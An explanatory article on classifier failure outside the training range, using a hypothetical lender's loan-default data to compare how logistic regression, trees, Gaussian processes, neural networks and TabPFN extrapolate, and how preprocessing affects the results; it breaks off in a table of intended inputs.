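# Classifiers and inputs outside their training range: causes of failure, checks and remedies

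## What a classifier can and cannot learn from a narrow range of inputs

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank may use one to separate loan applicants who are likely to repay from those likely to default, and a hospital may use one to pick out scans that show a tumour. A training algorithm fits a rule to past cases whose class is known, and the classifier then applies that rule to new cases. This works well when the new cases resemble the past ones. When they do not, the classifier still returns an answer in the usual format and without a warning, even though the past cases may provide no basis for it.

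### The loan example and the basic terms

A hypothetical lender has records of 10,000 past loans. Its borrowers earned between $20,000 and $150,000 a year; 6,200 earned less than $60,000, 3,000 earned from $60,000 to $100,000, and 800 earned more than that. About 1,100 borrowers (11%) defaulted. The lender trains a classifier on these records to predict default. Two people then apply for loans, one earning $400,000 a year and the other $2 million.

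Each measured input to the classifier, such as income or the amount borrowed, is a feature. In the lender's records, the amount borrowed ranges from $1,000 to $50,000. For each applicant, the classifier returns a predicted probability, which is an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely the applicant is to default. The lender refuses applicants whose predicted probability is above some cut-off.

A common score for such a classifier is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen defaulter above a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. With 1,100 defaulters and 8,900 borrowers who repaid, there are 9.79 million such pairs, and a classifier with an AUROC of 0.80 orders about 7.8 million of them correctly. AUROC depends only on this order, so halving every predicted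 probability would leave it unchanged, and a classifier can have a high AUROC even if its probabilities are wrong.

The training range of a feature is the interval between its lowest and highest values in the training data, here $20,000 to $150,000 for income. The training support is the region of feature combinations where the process that produced the training data can place examples. The range can be read directly from the records, but Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) note in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that the support is often unknown and difficult to estimate when there are several features. They define extrapolation as inference outside the support. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses the same boundary, treating inputs as out of support where the density of the training data is zero.

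Data are in-distribution if they come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. Out-of-distribution data are a broader category than data that require extrapolation. For example, a batch of applicants who all earn between $100,000 and $150,000 is out-of-distribution because only 8% of past borrowers earned that much, but the lender has records of similar people, so classifying these applicants isn't extrapolation.

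### Why the data leave the answer open

Let x be an applicant's features, y the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), p(y = 1 | x) the true probability of default given those features, and S the training support. Suppose there are two candidates for the true probability. Function A falls to 5% at an income of $150,000 and stays at 5% for every higher income. Function B equals A up to $150,000 and then climbs to 30% at $400,000 and 60% at $2 million. A could be true because high earners may have savings to fall back on, and B could be true because their incomes may come from ventures that can collapse in a bad year.

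The probability of obtaining the lender's records is a product with one factor per loan. Each factor is the chance of drawing a borrower with features x multiplied by the chance of that borrower's outcome given x. Every borrower in the records lies in S, where the two functions are equal, so each factor is the same under A as under B. The records are therefore equally probable under A and B, as would be any other set of records from the same process, however large. The training algorithm will produce some number for the applicant on $400,000, but that number comes from assumptions built into the algorithm and cannot be right under both A and B.

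Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, prove a general result of this kind for two classes and labels without noise. For any collection of at least three candidate rules over a countably infinite set of inputs, and any evaluation that gives every input some weight, there is a training distribution spread over infinitely many inputs on which every learning algorithm can fail. At any sample size, some rule in the collection leaves the algorithm with an error above a fixed level at least half the time. If the collection is finite and the training distribution gives every input a positive probability, one sample size is enough for all the rules. Training therefore has to reach the inputs on which the candidate rules disagree, however many distinct inputs it includes. The theorem shows only that a bad training distribution exists, so a narrow one can still be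 adequate. The lender's records, for example, would be enough if the lender had independent grounds for ruling out B.

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) extends the point to interventions that set a feature to a value outside its support. Two causal models can fit the same observed data but predict different outcomes for such an intervention.

The standard check on a classifier is to split the records at random, train on, say, 80% of them and test on the rest. The lender's test set would then hold 2,000 loans, about 160 of them to borrowers above $100,000 and none to anybody above $150,000. A classifier that reproduces A and one that reproduces B agree on the predicted probability for each of the 2,000 loans, so they have the same accuracy and AUROC. Cross-validation repeats the split until every record has been used once for testing, but it draws on the same 10,000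 loans, so it can't distinguish the two classifiers either.

In practice two candidates seldom agree perfectly inside the training data, and a small disagreement might show which one is wrong. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculate how much it can help. They take two functions with a root-mean-square difference of ε over the training window, and n examples with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. If a test uses only data from the window, as held-out loss and cross-validation do, then for at least one of the two functions, the chance that the test picks it when it is the true one is at most Φ(√n · ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0 the limit is 50%. With 10,000 examples, it is 52% if ε is a thousandth of σ, and above 99% if ε is a twentieth of σ, so in the second case the bound no longer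 rules out a reliable choice. The result concerns numerical outcomes, so it does not transfer directly to default and repayment, but it shows when extra data help and when they are nearly useless.

The same paper gives a simple demonstration using the sine function. Two networks of identical design learned the function on the interval from −π to π, one from x itself and the other from sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3% on that interval. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was still 0.3%. The modellers had built the periodicity into the second network's inputs, and they could not have seen how much this mattered by testing only inside the original interval.

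As Pfister and Bühlmann put it, extrapolation is impossible without additional assumptions of this sort, and some assumptions narrow the possibilities more than others. *Engression* (2023) measures the remaining uncertainty as the largest possible disagreement, at a distance δ beyond the support, between two functions that agree within it. For linear functions this is zero, because two straight lines that coincide on an interval coincide everywhere. For functions whose slope never exceeds L it is 2Lδ. Suppose the lender assumes that the default probability changes by at most 0.1 percentage points per $1,000 of income. An income of $400,000 is $250,000 past the edge, so the probability can differ by up to 25 percentage points from its value of 5% at the edge. Since it cannot be negative, it lies between 0 and 30%. Function B is exactly at the upper limit. At $2 million the assumption permits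 anything from 0 to 100%. The lender cannot tell from the 10,000 records whether the assumption holds for incomes above $150,000.

### Rare inputs, values out of range and new combinations

Applicants who earn $140,000 are rare, but the training data include some. Suppose 40 past borrowers earned between $135,000 and $145,000. If their true default rate is 5%, the lender can expect two defaults among them, and the standard error of the observed rate is about 3.4 percentage points, so the estimate is poor. This is an ordinary shortage of data, which more records from the same source will fix. A hundred times as many such loans would cut the standard error to about a third of a percentage point.

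If a loan applicant's income of $400,000 is outside the range in the classifier's training data, collecting more records from the same source won't solve the problem. The lender can at least detect it by comparing the income with that range.

That comparison fails for an applicant who earns $22,000 and asks for $50,000. Both values occur in the records, but if the lender's rules never allowed more than $15,000 to anyone earning under $30,000, the pair lies outside the training support. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) calls this problem "combinatorial extrapolation" and studies an extreme version, in which each training example has at most one nonzero feature and the test examples vary all the features together. The functions a(x₁) + b(x₂) and a(x₁) + b(x₂) + c·x₁·x₂ are equal whenever x₁ or x₂ is zero, so such training data cannot determine c, which governs the combined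 effect of the two features, such as the added risk of a large loan on a small income.

Some unfamiliar values are harmless. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) considers a true rule that depends on only a few features and a learned rule that also uses only a few and fits every training example. It proves that, given a large enough sample, the learned rule generalizes to new data if they overlap with the training data on the features that at least one of the rules uses. An applicant's record-high application number is therefore harmless if neither rule uses it. At least one of the rules probably uses income, so an unfamiliar income may not be harmless.

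Distance from the training data can also be a misleading guide to whether a query's answer can be determined. In an experiment in *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a formula fitted to the data implied that the function repeats, and that some distant queries therefore have the same answers as points in the training data. On average, these queries were farther from their nearest training example than the queries whose answers remained undetermined (1.16 against 0.82). A detector that rejects distant queries would have tended to reject the wrong ones. This result depends on accepting the formula, because the data alone determine none of these answers.

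### Covariate shift and relation shift

The joint distribution of features and outcomes factors as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), and either factor can change between training and use. Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same, a definition that *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits to the statistician Shimodaira. It occurs, for example, if the lender opens a branch in a wealthy district and the share of applicants with incomes above $100,000 rises from 8% to 30%, while applicants at each income default as often as before. Relation shift, which papers write as Y|X shift, is a change in p(y | x). It occurs, for example, if a recession doubles the default rate at every income while the mix of applicants stays the same.

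Covariate shift can make an ordinary test unreliable, even without extrapolation. Cross-validation averages over the old mix of applicants, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that this gives biased results once the mix changes.

The covariate shift assumption, that p(y | x) is the same in training and testing, does not make training data useful for testing if the two sets share no inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which points lie at equal steps along a line, with spacing as fine as one likes. Training draws only on every second point, all with label 0, and testing draws on the points in between, all with label 1. No point occurs in both sets, so the assumption holds. Yet the best threshold rule for the training points is wrong on nearly all of the test points.

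The lender also cannot use its data to check whether the relation has changed at $400,000, because the records give no default rate there for comparison. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the relation only over inputs common to both populations. Their method splits a loss of performance into the parts caused by more frequent hard cases among familiar inputs, a changed relation on the shared inputs, and inputs that were rare or absent in training. In their motivating example, a classifier of employment status trained on census data from West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The nine-point drop alone does not show whether to reweight the old records, look for new features or survey the groups that West Virginia lacked.

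For tabular data, relation shift may be the more common problem. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues examined 169 pairs of populations between which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Relation shift accounted for the larger part of the loss in most pairs (the paper gives the share of such pairs as both 80% and 87.2%). *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the study, covers 172 pairs and again finds relation shift the most prevalent. The researchers suspect that missing features are the cause, since a table may record a person's income and occupation but not the state of the local economy. Most of their comparisons were between places, and covariate shift dominated in one comparison between years, so the percentages don't give a general rate. The lender could easily face both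 problems at once, because people with incomes of $2 million lie outside its training support and may also differ from past borrowers in ways that its records don't measure.

### Where narrow data come from

Earlier decisions often determine which cases enter the training data. For example, a lender learns whether a borrower defaults only if it approved the loan. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) lists such selection bias as a source of covariate shift, along with data gathered for generic use. Other records come from a single region or period, such as one low-wage county during a boom. Sometimes a form caps every income at $150,000, or a cleaning script deletes higher figures as typing errors, so the training range ends there even though some borrowers earn more.

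Strange values can also arise after training, in the software that feeds the classifier. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in the population from faults in this software and point out that either can cause the same shift. For example, an applicant with a recorded income of $2 million may really earn that much, or she may earn $20,000 and a new version of the form may have sent the figure in cents.

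## How different classifiers behave beyond their training range

The lender's records do not determine the default rate at an income of $400,000, so a classifier's output there depends on the form of its rule. Some rules continue the last trend without limit, while others level off or fall back to a preset value. In the formulas below, x is income in thousands of dollars, so the records run from 20 to 150 and the two applicants have incomes of 400 and 2,000. The other features stay fixed unless mentioned.

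Several of the formulas give the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts log-odds back to a probability.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. When income, x, is the only feature, this is a straight line. Suppose training produces the line −1 − 0.02x. Applied at the midpoints of the three income bands (40, 80 and 125), this rule predicts about 1,110 defaults across the 10,000 loans. The records contain about 1,100, so the rule passes a basic check.

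The log-odds of default continue along the same line beyond an income of $150,000. Every extra $1,000 of income multiplies the odds of default by e^(−0.02), or about 0.98, so roughly every $35,000 halves them. At incomes of $150,000, $400,000 and $2 million, the log-odds are −4, −9 and −41, which correspond to default probabilities of 1.8%, 0.012% and about 10^-18. The last figure amounts to certainty that the applicant will repay, and it is based entirely on borrowers who earned at most $150,000.

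The effect of a small error in the slope also grows with distance. Suppose the correct slope were −0.015 and the log-odds at an income of 60 were still −2.2. The probability at 150 would be 2.8% instead of 1.8%, which the lender might not notice. At 400 it would be 0.068% instead of 0.012%, more than five times as high. A confidence interval for the slope would account for this kind of error, but not for the possibility that the line bends after 150.

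### Trees, boosted trees and nearest neighbours

A decision tree uses a series of tests, such as whether income is below 120, to sort cases into final groups, called leaves. The predicted probability of default is the share of defaulters among the training cases in a leaf. Training algorithms place thresholds between observed values, so no income threshold can lie above 150, the highest income in the training data. If the highest threshold is 120, and 9 of the 300 training borrowers above it defaulted, the tree predicts a 3% probability of default at incomes of 150, 400 and 2,000.

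A combination of many trees still has a flat tail. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees, while boosted trees add up small corrections to the log-odds, F(x) = F₀ + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …, with one correction from each tree. In both cases, each tree's output is constant above its own highest income threshold, so the combined output is constant above the highest threshold in the whole collection.

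Boosted trees can give a new combination of familiar values a higher prediction than any in the training data. For example, one tree might add 0.8 to the log-odds for a low income, and another might add 1.1 for a large loan. If the lender never made large loans to people on low incomes, no past borrower received both additions, and the total for such an applicant can exceed every earlier prediction. That total depends on the assumption that the two risks add up on the log-odds scale.

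A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training cases closest to the applicant and returns the share of them that defaulted. With income as the only feature and k = 50, the neighbours of both applicants are the 50 highest earners in the records. If two of them defaulted, the classifier returns 4% for both applicants.

With several features, the answer still levels off, but an extreme value of one feature can make the others irrelevant. Let the distance depend on income x and loan amount a, both in thousands of dollars. For two past borrowers with incomes x₁ > x₂ and amounts a₁ and a₂, the difference between their squared distances from the applicant is

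−2x(x₁ − x₂) + x₁² − x₂² + (a − a₁)² − (a − a₂)².

Only the first term depends on the applicant's income, and it falls without limit as x rises. The past borrower with the higher income therefore ends up closer, whatever the loan amounts. Suppose an applicant wants $45,000. One past borrower earned $150,000 and borrowed $5,000, and a second earned $140,000 and borrowed $45,000. If the applicant earns $150,000, the second borrower is closer, with a squared distance of 100 compared with 1,600 for the first. If the applicant earns $400,000, the first is closer (64,100 compared with 67,600), even though the second borrowed exactly the amount the applicant wants.

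### Gaussian processes and other local models

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The modeller chooses a prior mean m(x), the function's expected value at x before any data, and a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, s²·exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²). This kernel is local because the covariance fades as the inputs move apart, at a rate set by the length ℓ.

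Given observed values y with noise variance σ², the prediction at a new input x* has

mean m(x*) + k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m) and variance k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*.

K contains the covariances among the training inputs, k* contains those between x* and the training inputs, and m without an argument is the prior mean at the training inputs. Far from the data, every entry of k* approaches zero, so the mean and variance return to their prior values, m(x*) and k(x*, x*). With ℓ = 30, the correlation between the function's values at incomes of 150 and 180 is 0.61. Between 150 and 240 it is 0.01, and between 150 and 400 it is less than 10^-15.

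In a Gaussian process classifier, the process describes the log-odds and software has to approximate the formulas, but predictions far from the training data still return to the prior. Suppose the lender sets the prior mean to −2.09, the log-odds of its overall default rate of 11%, with a prior standard deviation of 1. The predicted probability of default at an income of $400,000 is then about 14.5%, because averaging over uncertain log-odds pulls it towards 50%. With a prior mean of zero, it is exactly 50%. Both figures come from the modeller's prior and contain no information about people who earn $400,000.

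Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a similar result for radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose outputs are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points. With K classes, each predicted probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(α / ln(1 + Kε)).

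A larger γ makes the bumps narrower, and α measures how much the weights of the bumps differ between classes. For a loan classifier with K = 2, γ = 1/1,800 (equivalent to ℓ = 30), α = 100 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 124, so the classifier would give anyone earning more than $274,000 a default probability between 49% and 51%.

A Gaussian process returns to its prior far from the training data only if its kernel is local. With a linear kernel, its mean continues in a straight line and its variance keeps growing.

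### Bayesian oblique trees

An oblique tree splits on weighted sums of features, such as income minus ten times the loan amount, whereas an ordinary tree splits on one feature at a time. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) starts from a Bayesian oblique tree, which has a probability distribution over the weights of each split. To make a prediction, the program repeatedly draws weights from these distributions and follows the input to a leaf, then averages the results. In the earlier design, each leaf returned the average of its training targets, so the predictions flattened outside the training range.

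The 2026 design adds a Gaussian process to each leaf. The predicted mean for an input x in a leaf is (1 − w)·ȳ + w·μ(x), where ȳ is the leaf's average target and μ(x) is the mean of its Gaussian process. The weight is w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − τ)/T)), where d is the distance from x to the centre of the leaf's data, scaled by their spread, τ is a threshold and T sets how gradually w changes with d. Suppose a leaf has a mean income of 130 and a standard deviation of 10, with τ = 5 and T = 1. For an income of 150, d is 2 and w is about 5%, so the leaf average gets about 95% of the weight. For an income of 400, d is 27 and w is almost 1, so the prediction comes almost entirely from the Gaussian process.

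With a local kernel, the prediction far from the training data returns to the leaf's prior mean, and its variance rises to the prior variance. The program fits the prior mean to the cases in that leaf, so a constant prior mean will usually lie near the leaf's average. The prediction for an income of 400 might then be close to an ordinary tree's, and the main gain would be the wider uncertainty.

On 20 benchmark datasets, the new trees had a lower error than the old ones on 14, tied on one and did worse on five. This comparison is biased in favour of the new trees, because Andonovikj and colleagues chose between two kernels by their error on the test data. In a separate test, a new tree learned a linear function of three inputs between 0 and 1 and then predicted at inputs between 1.3 and 2. Its error was well below that of the old trees, and its reported uncertainty was higher than inside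 the training range. However, a linear target suits a kernel with a linear component, and one of the two benchmark kernels had such a component. All the experiments predict numerical outcomes, and Andonovikj and colleagues leave classification to future work.

### ReLU networks and their affine regions

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs the larger of that number and zero. A unit is off when its output is zero and on otherwise.

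For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. With one hidden layer, the output is

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights, b₁ and b₂ are the constants, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Multiplying out gives f(x) = Vx + a, with V = W₂DW₁ and a = W₂Db₁ + b₂. The matrix D changes only where x crosses a boundary at which some unit switches on or off. The same substitution works layer by layer in deeper networks. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, each with its own affine function, and some of these regions extend to infinity.

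A very small network shows how this can go wrong for the lender. Its log-odds of default are

−1 − 0.02·max(0, x) + 0.03·max(0, x − 150).

The second unit is off for incomes up to 150, and the network gives exactly the same predictions as the logistic regression above. Beyond 150, the log-odds are −4 + 0.01(x − 150), so the predicted risk rises with income. The predicted default probability is 18% at an income of 400 and over 99.9999% at 2,000.

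No loan in the records supports this upturn. The second unit is off for all 10,000 borrowers, so small changes to its weights do not affect the training error. If the unit stays off throughout training, ordinary gradient descent leaves its weights at their random starting values. Different starting values could have produced a downturn. A monotone constraint, which prevents the predicted risk from rising with income, would have ruled out the upturn.

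Since there are only finitely many regions, every ReLU network eventually follows a straight line in any direction, but this argument does not say how soon. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove a rate for networks with one hidden layer and squared-error loss, in an idealised setting known as the neural tangent kernel regime. The network there is infinitely wide, has suitably scaled random starting weights, and learns by gradient descent in infinitesimal steps. For any direction v from the origin, the theorem states that

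[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t → ∞, for every h > 0,

where β_v is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope is within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε, so halving the deviation from a straight line takes about twice the distance.

In the experiments, the predictions of practical networks became linear even faster. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training data explained more than 99% of the variance every time, so the networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The theorem does not cover the cross-entropy loss that classifiers normally use, so for the lender's network it is certain only that the log-odds eventually follow a straight line.

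The networks can extrapolate a linear target, but only if the training data cover enough directions. The second theorem of Xu and colleagues assumes that the target is βᵀx and that the training support contains a connected set with points in every direction from the origin. In the same idealised setting, the network's output then converges to the target everywhere as the number of examples grows. In experiments, the errors were much larger when some features took only positive values or one feature never varied.

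The lender's raw data don't meet this condition, because incomes and loan amounts are all positive. Subtracting the average from each feature moves the origin to the average borrower. If that borrower lies well inside the support of the training data, there are training cases in every direction from the new origin. This is a reason to centre the features, although the theorem would help only if the true log-odds were linear with no constant term.

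### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

A network with K classes has one output per class, f₁ to f_K, and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K)). Hein and colleagues proved that, because the outputs eventually follow a straight line as an input x is scaled up, the probability of some class tends to 1 at the point βx as β grows. This holds for almost every x, provided that no region's matrix V has two identical rows, where each row contains the weights of one class.

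The points βx with β ≥ 0 form a ray. Each region is convex, so the ray meets it in at most one interval. Finitely many of these intervals cover the ray, so one of them must be infinitely long, and beyond some point the ray stays in that region.

In that region, the output for class k is f_k(βx) = β(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. The difference between the outputs for classes k and r is β(v_k − v_r) · x + (a_k − a_r). Because the rows differ, (v_k − v_r) · x is zero only for inputs on a plane through the origin (or its equivalent in higher dimensions). There are finitely many pairs of classes and regions, so these inputs together have zero volume. For every other x, one class has a larger slope in β, v_k · x, than the rest.

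That class's lead over each other class grows in proportion to β. The class's probability is 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead)), where the sum has one term for each other class. As β grows, every term shrinks to zero, so the probability approaches 1.

With two classes, the lead is the log-odds. The logistic regression is a special case with a single region. Its slope is negative, so its predicted probability of repayment approaches 1 far from the training data. The small network has a positive slope, so its predicted probability of default approaches 1 instead. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that confidence becomes high, not which class is predicted.

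The theorem also doesn't cover moderate distances. The small network's default probability is 1.8% at an income of $150,000, 50% at $550,000 and 99% at about $1,010,000. The 50% is only the point where the line crosses zero, although someone looking at that applicant might mistake it for caution. Dividing the outputs by a constant, a common way to soften probabilities, changes the slope but not the limit. Confidence is therefore an unreliable way to detect inputs outside the training range, although training on noise images can lower it.

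Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns high confidence on inputs far from the training data. They note that it does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between fixed limits. It could apply to a feature such as income, which has no fixed upper limit.

### Smooth activations and normalisation

Many modern networks replace ReLU with the smooth function GELU, defined as z·Φ(z), where z is the unit's weighted sum and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The output is nearly z when z is large and positive, and nearly zero when z is large and negative. One might therefore expect a GELU network to diverge on one side of the data and level off on the other.

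*Exactness at Inference* describes a network with 64 GELU units that learned the function x² on the interval from −3 to 3. The outputs of the 34 units with positive input weights grew as x increased, and those of the 30 units with negative weights grew as x decreased. Far from the data, the network's slope was +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Of 15 networks with different widths and random starts, 14 diverged on both sides. In the other network, all the input weights were positive, and the output levelled off to a constant on the left.

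Two GELU units are enough to produce an output that grows without limit in both directions. The sum of z·Φ(z) and its mirror image (−z)·Φ(−z) is z·(Φ(z) − Φ(−z)), which approaches |z| as z moves far from 0 in either direction. If the log-odds of a classifier with GELU units diverged like this, its probabilities would again approach 0 or 1.

The output of a sigmoid unit has upper and lower limits, so the output of a network with one hidden layer of these units levels off far outside the training range. In the same experiment, it levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the target was 9 at both edges of the data. The level depends on the sum of the units' contributions and may not be close to the last observed value.

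Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, can also prevent its output from diverging, though the output can still be wrong. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that, in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single such layer keeps the output bounded at any distance from the data, whereas without one the expected output can be arbitrarily large.

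*Exactness at Inference* also describes a finding by Kang and colleagues that the predictions of networks with many inputs often move towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the single prediction that best fits the training data, which for the lender would be a default probability of 11%. The pattern appeared on eight datasets, in both convolutional and transformer networks. A large network with normalisation may therefore behave quite differently from a small one that reads a few columns of a loan table.

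### In-context tabular models

An in-context tabular model, such as TabPFN, is a pretrained model that takes a labelled table as input and predicts the labels of new rows without retraining. The lender would supply its 10,000 loans as the labelled table. TabPFN's developers trained its second version on about 130 million synthetic datasets from randomly generated causal models (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *TabPFN*). They divided each dataset into a labelled part and a test part, and the model learned to predict the test labels from the labelled part. As a result, it approximates a Bayesian average over many possible data-generating processes.

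No simple formula describes how a model like TabPFN v2 behaves outside the range of its labelled data, so the evidence comes from experiments. *From Tables to Time* (2025), which applies TabPFN v2 to forecasting, attributes its behaviour to the synthetic datasets used to train it. The labelled and test parts of each dataset come from the same distribution, so the test targets usually fall within the range of the labelled ones. The model is therefore rarely trained to continue a trend, and its predictions stay within or close to the range of the observed targets.

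Zhang and colleagues fitted TabPFN v2 and a Gaussian process to 31 points between −1 and 1, then compared their predictions from −4.5 to 4.5. Outside the data, TabPFN's predictions stayed near the last observed value, while the Gaussian process's predictions soon returned to the prior mean of zero. For a linear target, TabPFN's 95% prediction intervals outside the data contained 98% of the outcomes, compared with 72% for the Gaussian process. For a quadratic target, they contained 68% and 8%. The Gaussian process's intervals for the quadratic target were only 1.9 wide on average, although the target rises from 1 at the edge of the data to about 20. When predictions return to the prior, the intervals therefore reflect the uncertainty adequately only if the prior variance is large enough.

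McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, tested the original TabPFN classifier on a single feature with one training point per class, at −1 and +1. Beyond each point, the predicted probability moved back towards 50%, whereas a logistic regression would have become steadily more certain. The second version of TabPFN produced bumpier probability curves. When the classes alternated along a line, the original model did not continue the pattern, and its probabilities drifted towards 50% as the number of cycles grew.

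Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, offer a simplified model that would explain such a return. In the case of two classes, the predicted default probability is

p = (απ + Wq) / (α + W),

where π is a prior probability, α is the strength of the prior, W is the total weight of the past borrowers and q is their weighted default rate. The weight of each borrower falls to zero with distance. With π = 11%, α = 1 and q = 3%, the prediction is 3.1% when W is 100, 7% when W is 1 and 10.9% when W is 0.01.

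Real in-context models follow this pattern only sometimes. On a table of fetal heart recordings, Wu and colleagues found that TabPFN's confidence on correctly classified rows fell with distance from the labelled table, more steeply than it did for tree models or an ordinary neural network. On three other tables, TabPFN's confidence on such rows was higher for those farther away.

TabPFN's behaviour can also change between versions. In *TabularMath* (2026), a benchmark built from arithmetic problems, TabPFN v2.5 partly followed targets beyond the training range, which tree ensembles could not do. The developers have since released versions 3 and 3.5, so the lender would have to test the version it uses.

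### Predictions for the loan applicants

The three fully specified loan classifiers give the following default probabilities.

| Classifier | $150,000 | $400,000 | $2 million | Predicted defaults per 1,000 applicants at $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.8% | 0.012% | about 10^-18 | 0.12 |
| Decision tree | 3% | 3% | 3% | 30 |
| Small ReLU network | 1.8% | 18% | over 99.9999% | 182 |

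The classifiers' predictions differ little at an income of $150,000. The 40 past borrowers near that income are too few to tell which prediction is better, because the standard error of their default rate is larger than the gap between 1.8% and 3%.

Suppose the true default rate at $400,000 is 6%. Out of 1,000 such applicants, 60 would default. The logistic regression predicts 0.12 defaults, too low by a factor of 500. The tree predicts half the true number and the network about three times as many. A lender that used the logistic regression to decide how much to set aside for expected losses would have almost nothing to cover them.

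The tree comes closest because the true rate in this case happens to be near the rate at the edge of the data. Under function B from the previous section, the true rate at $400,000 is 30%, so 300 of the 1,000 would default and the network's 182 would be the closest of the three. The tree is a good choice only if the lender has reason to believe that risk levels off.

With any cut-off between 3% and 18%, the lender would refuse the applicant on $400,000 if it used the network but approve her if it used either of the other classifiers. The logistic regression ranks the applicant on $2 million as safer than everyone in the records, while the network ranks the same applicant as the riskiest.

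### How preprocessing changes the result

Preprocessing converts raw features into the classifier's numerical inputs, and it can affect the classifier's behavior beyond the training range as much as the choice of model can.

Standard scaling subtracts the mean of the training data and divides by their standard deviation. If income has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 30, incomes of 150, 400 and 2,000 become 3, 11.3 and 64.7, so extreme values remain extreme. The logistic regression becomes −2.2 − 0.6z for scaled income z, which gives the same probabilities as before. Scaling to the interval from 0 to 1 has the same limitation. An income of 150 becomes 1, but 400 becomes 2.9 and 2,000 becomes 15.2. Scaling can still affect the fit, for example by changing which borrowers are nearest neighbours.

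Clipping replaces every income above 150 with 150. Any classifier then makes the same prediction for those incomes as it does at 150, so the logistic regression and the small network both predict 1.8% for the two applicants, and the tree still predicts 3%. A Gaussian process no longer reverts to its prior, because the clipped input is close to training data.

A quantile transform replaces each income with the share of training incomes below it. An income of 60 becomes 0.62, 100 becomes 0.92, and any income of 150 or more becomes 1. Predictions are therefore constant from 150 upwards, as with clipping, but the transform also changes the shape of the prediction curve within the training range, because the log-odds in a logistic regression are now linear in rank rather than in income.

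Taking the logarithm of income makes a logistic regression's predicted default probability fall more slowly at high incomes, but it still falls. A logistic regression on log income that agrees with the original model at $30,000 and $100,000 predicts a default probability of 3.0% at $150,000, 0.98% at $400,000 and 0.15% at $2,000,000. The two models differ by less than two percentage points between $30,000 and $150,000, but at $400,000 the log-income model predicts 9.8 defaults per 1,000 applicants, about 80 times the original model's 0.12. Taking the logarithm has little effect on trees, because their splits depend on the order of the incomes, which a logarithm preserves.

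Some packages transform the data internally. McCarter notes, for example, that TabPFN can apply a power transformation to random subsets of the features when it averages several predictions. The lender should therefore examine how the whole system, including any steps inside the package, responds to raw incomes.

Clipping inputs to the training range prevents absurd probabilities, but it can also hide faulty data. If an income of $20,000 is entered in cents and read as $2 million, clipping reduces it to $150,000, and the logistic regression gives a default probability of 1.8% instead of the 19.8% it would give for the correct income. A lender that clips incomes should first compare the raw value with the training range.

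## Defining the intended inputs and measuring how much of them the data cover

The training range describes the lender's past borrowers. The lender may want to serve others too, so it needs a separate description of the applicants the classifier must handle. It can then measure how well the records cover those applicants.

### A written statement of intended inputs

The statement should give each feature's unit and range, the categories that may occur, any combinations that need special mention, and the cases in which the classifier returns no prediction. The lender's statement might look like this, with the records alongside.

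| Item | Intended inputs | Training records |
|---|---|---|
| Gross annual income | $20,000 to $500,000 | $20,000 to $150,000 |
| Loan amount | $1,000 to $50,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 |
| Time in current job | short (under two years) or long | both |
| Region | urban or rural | both |
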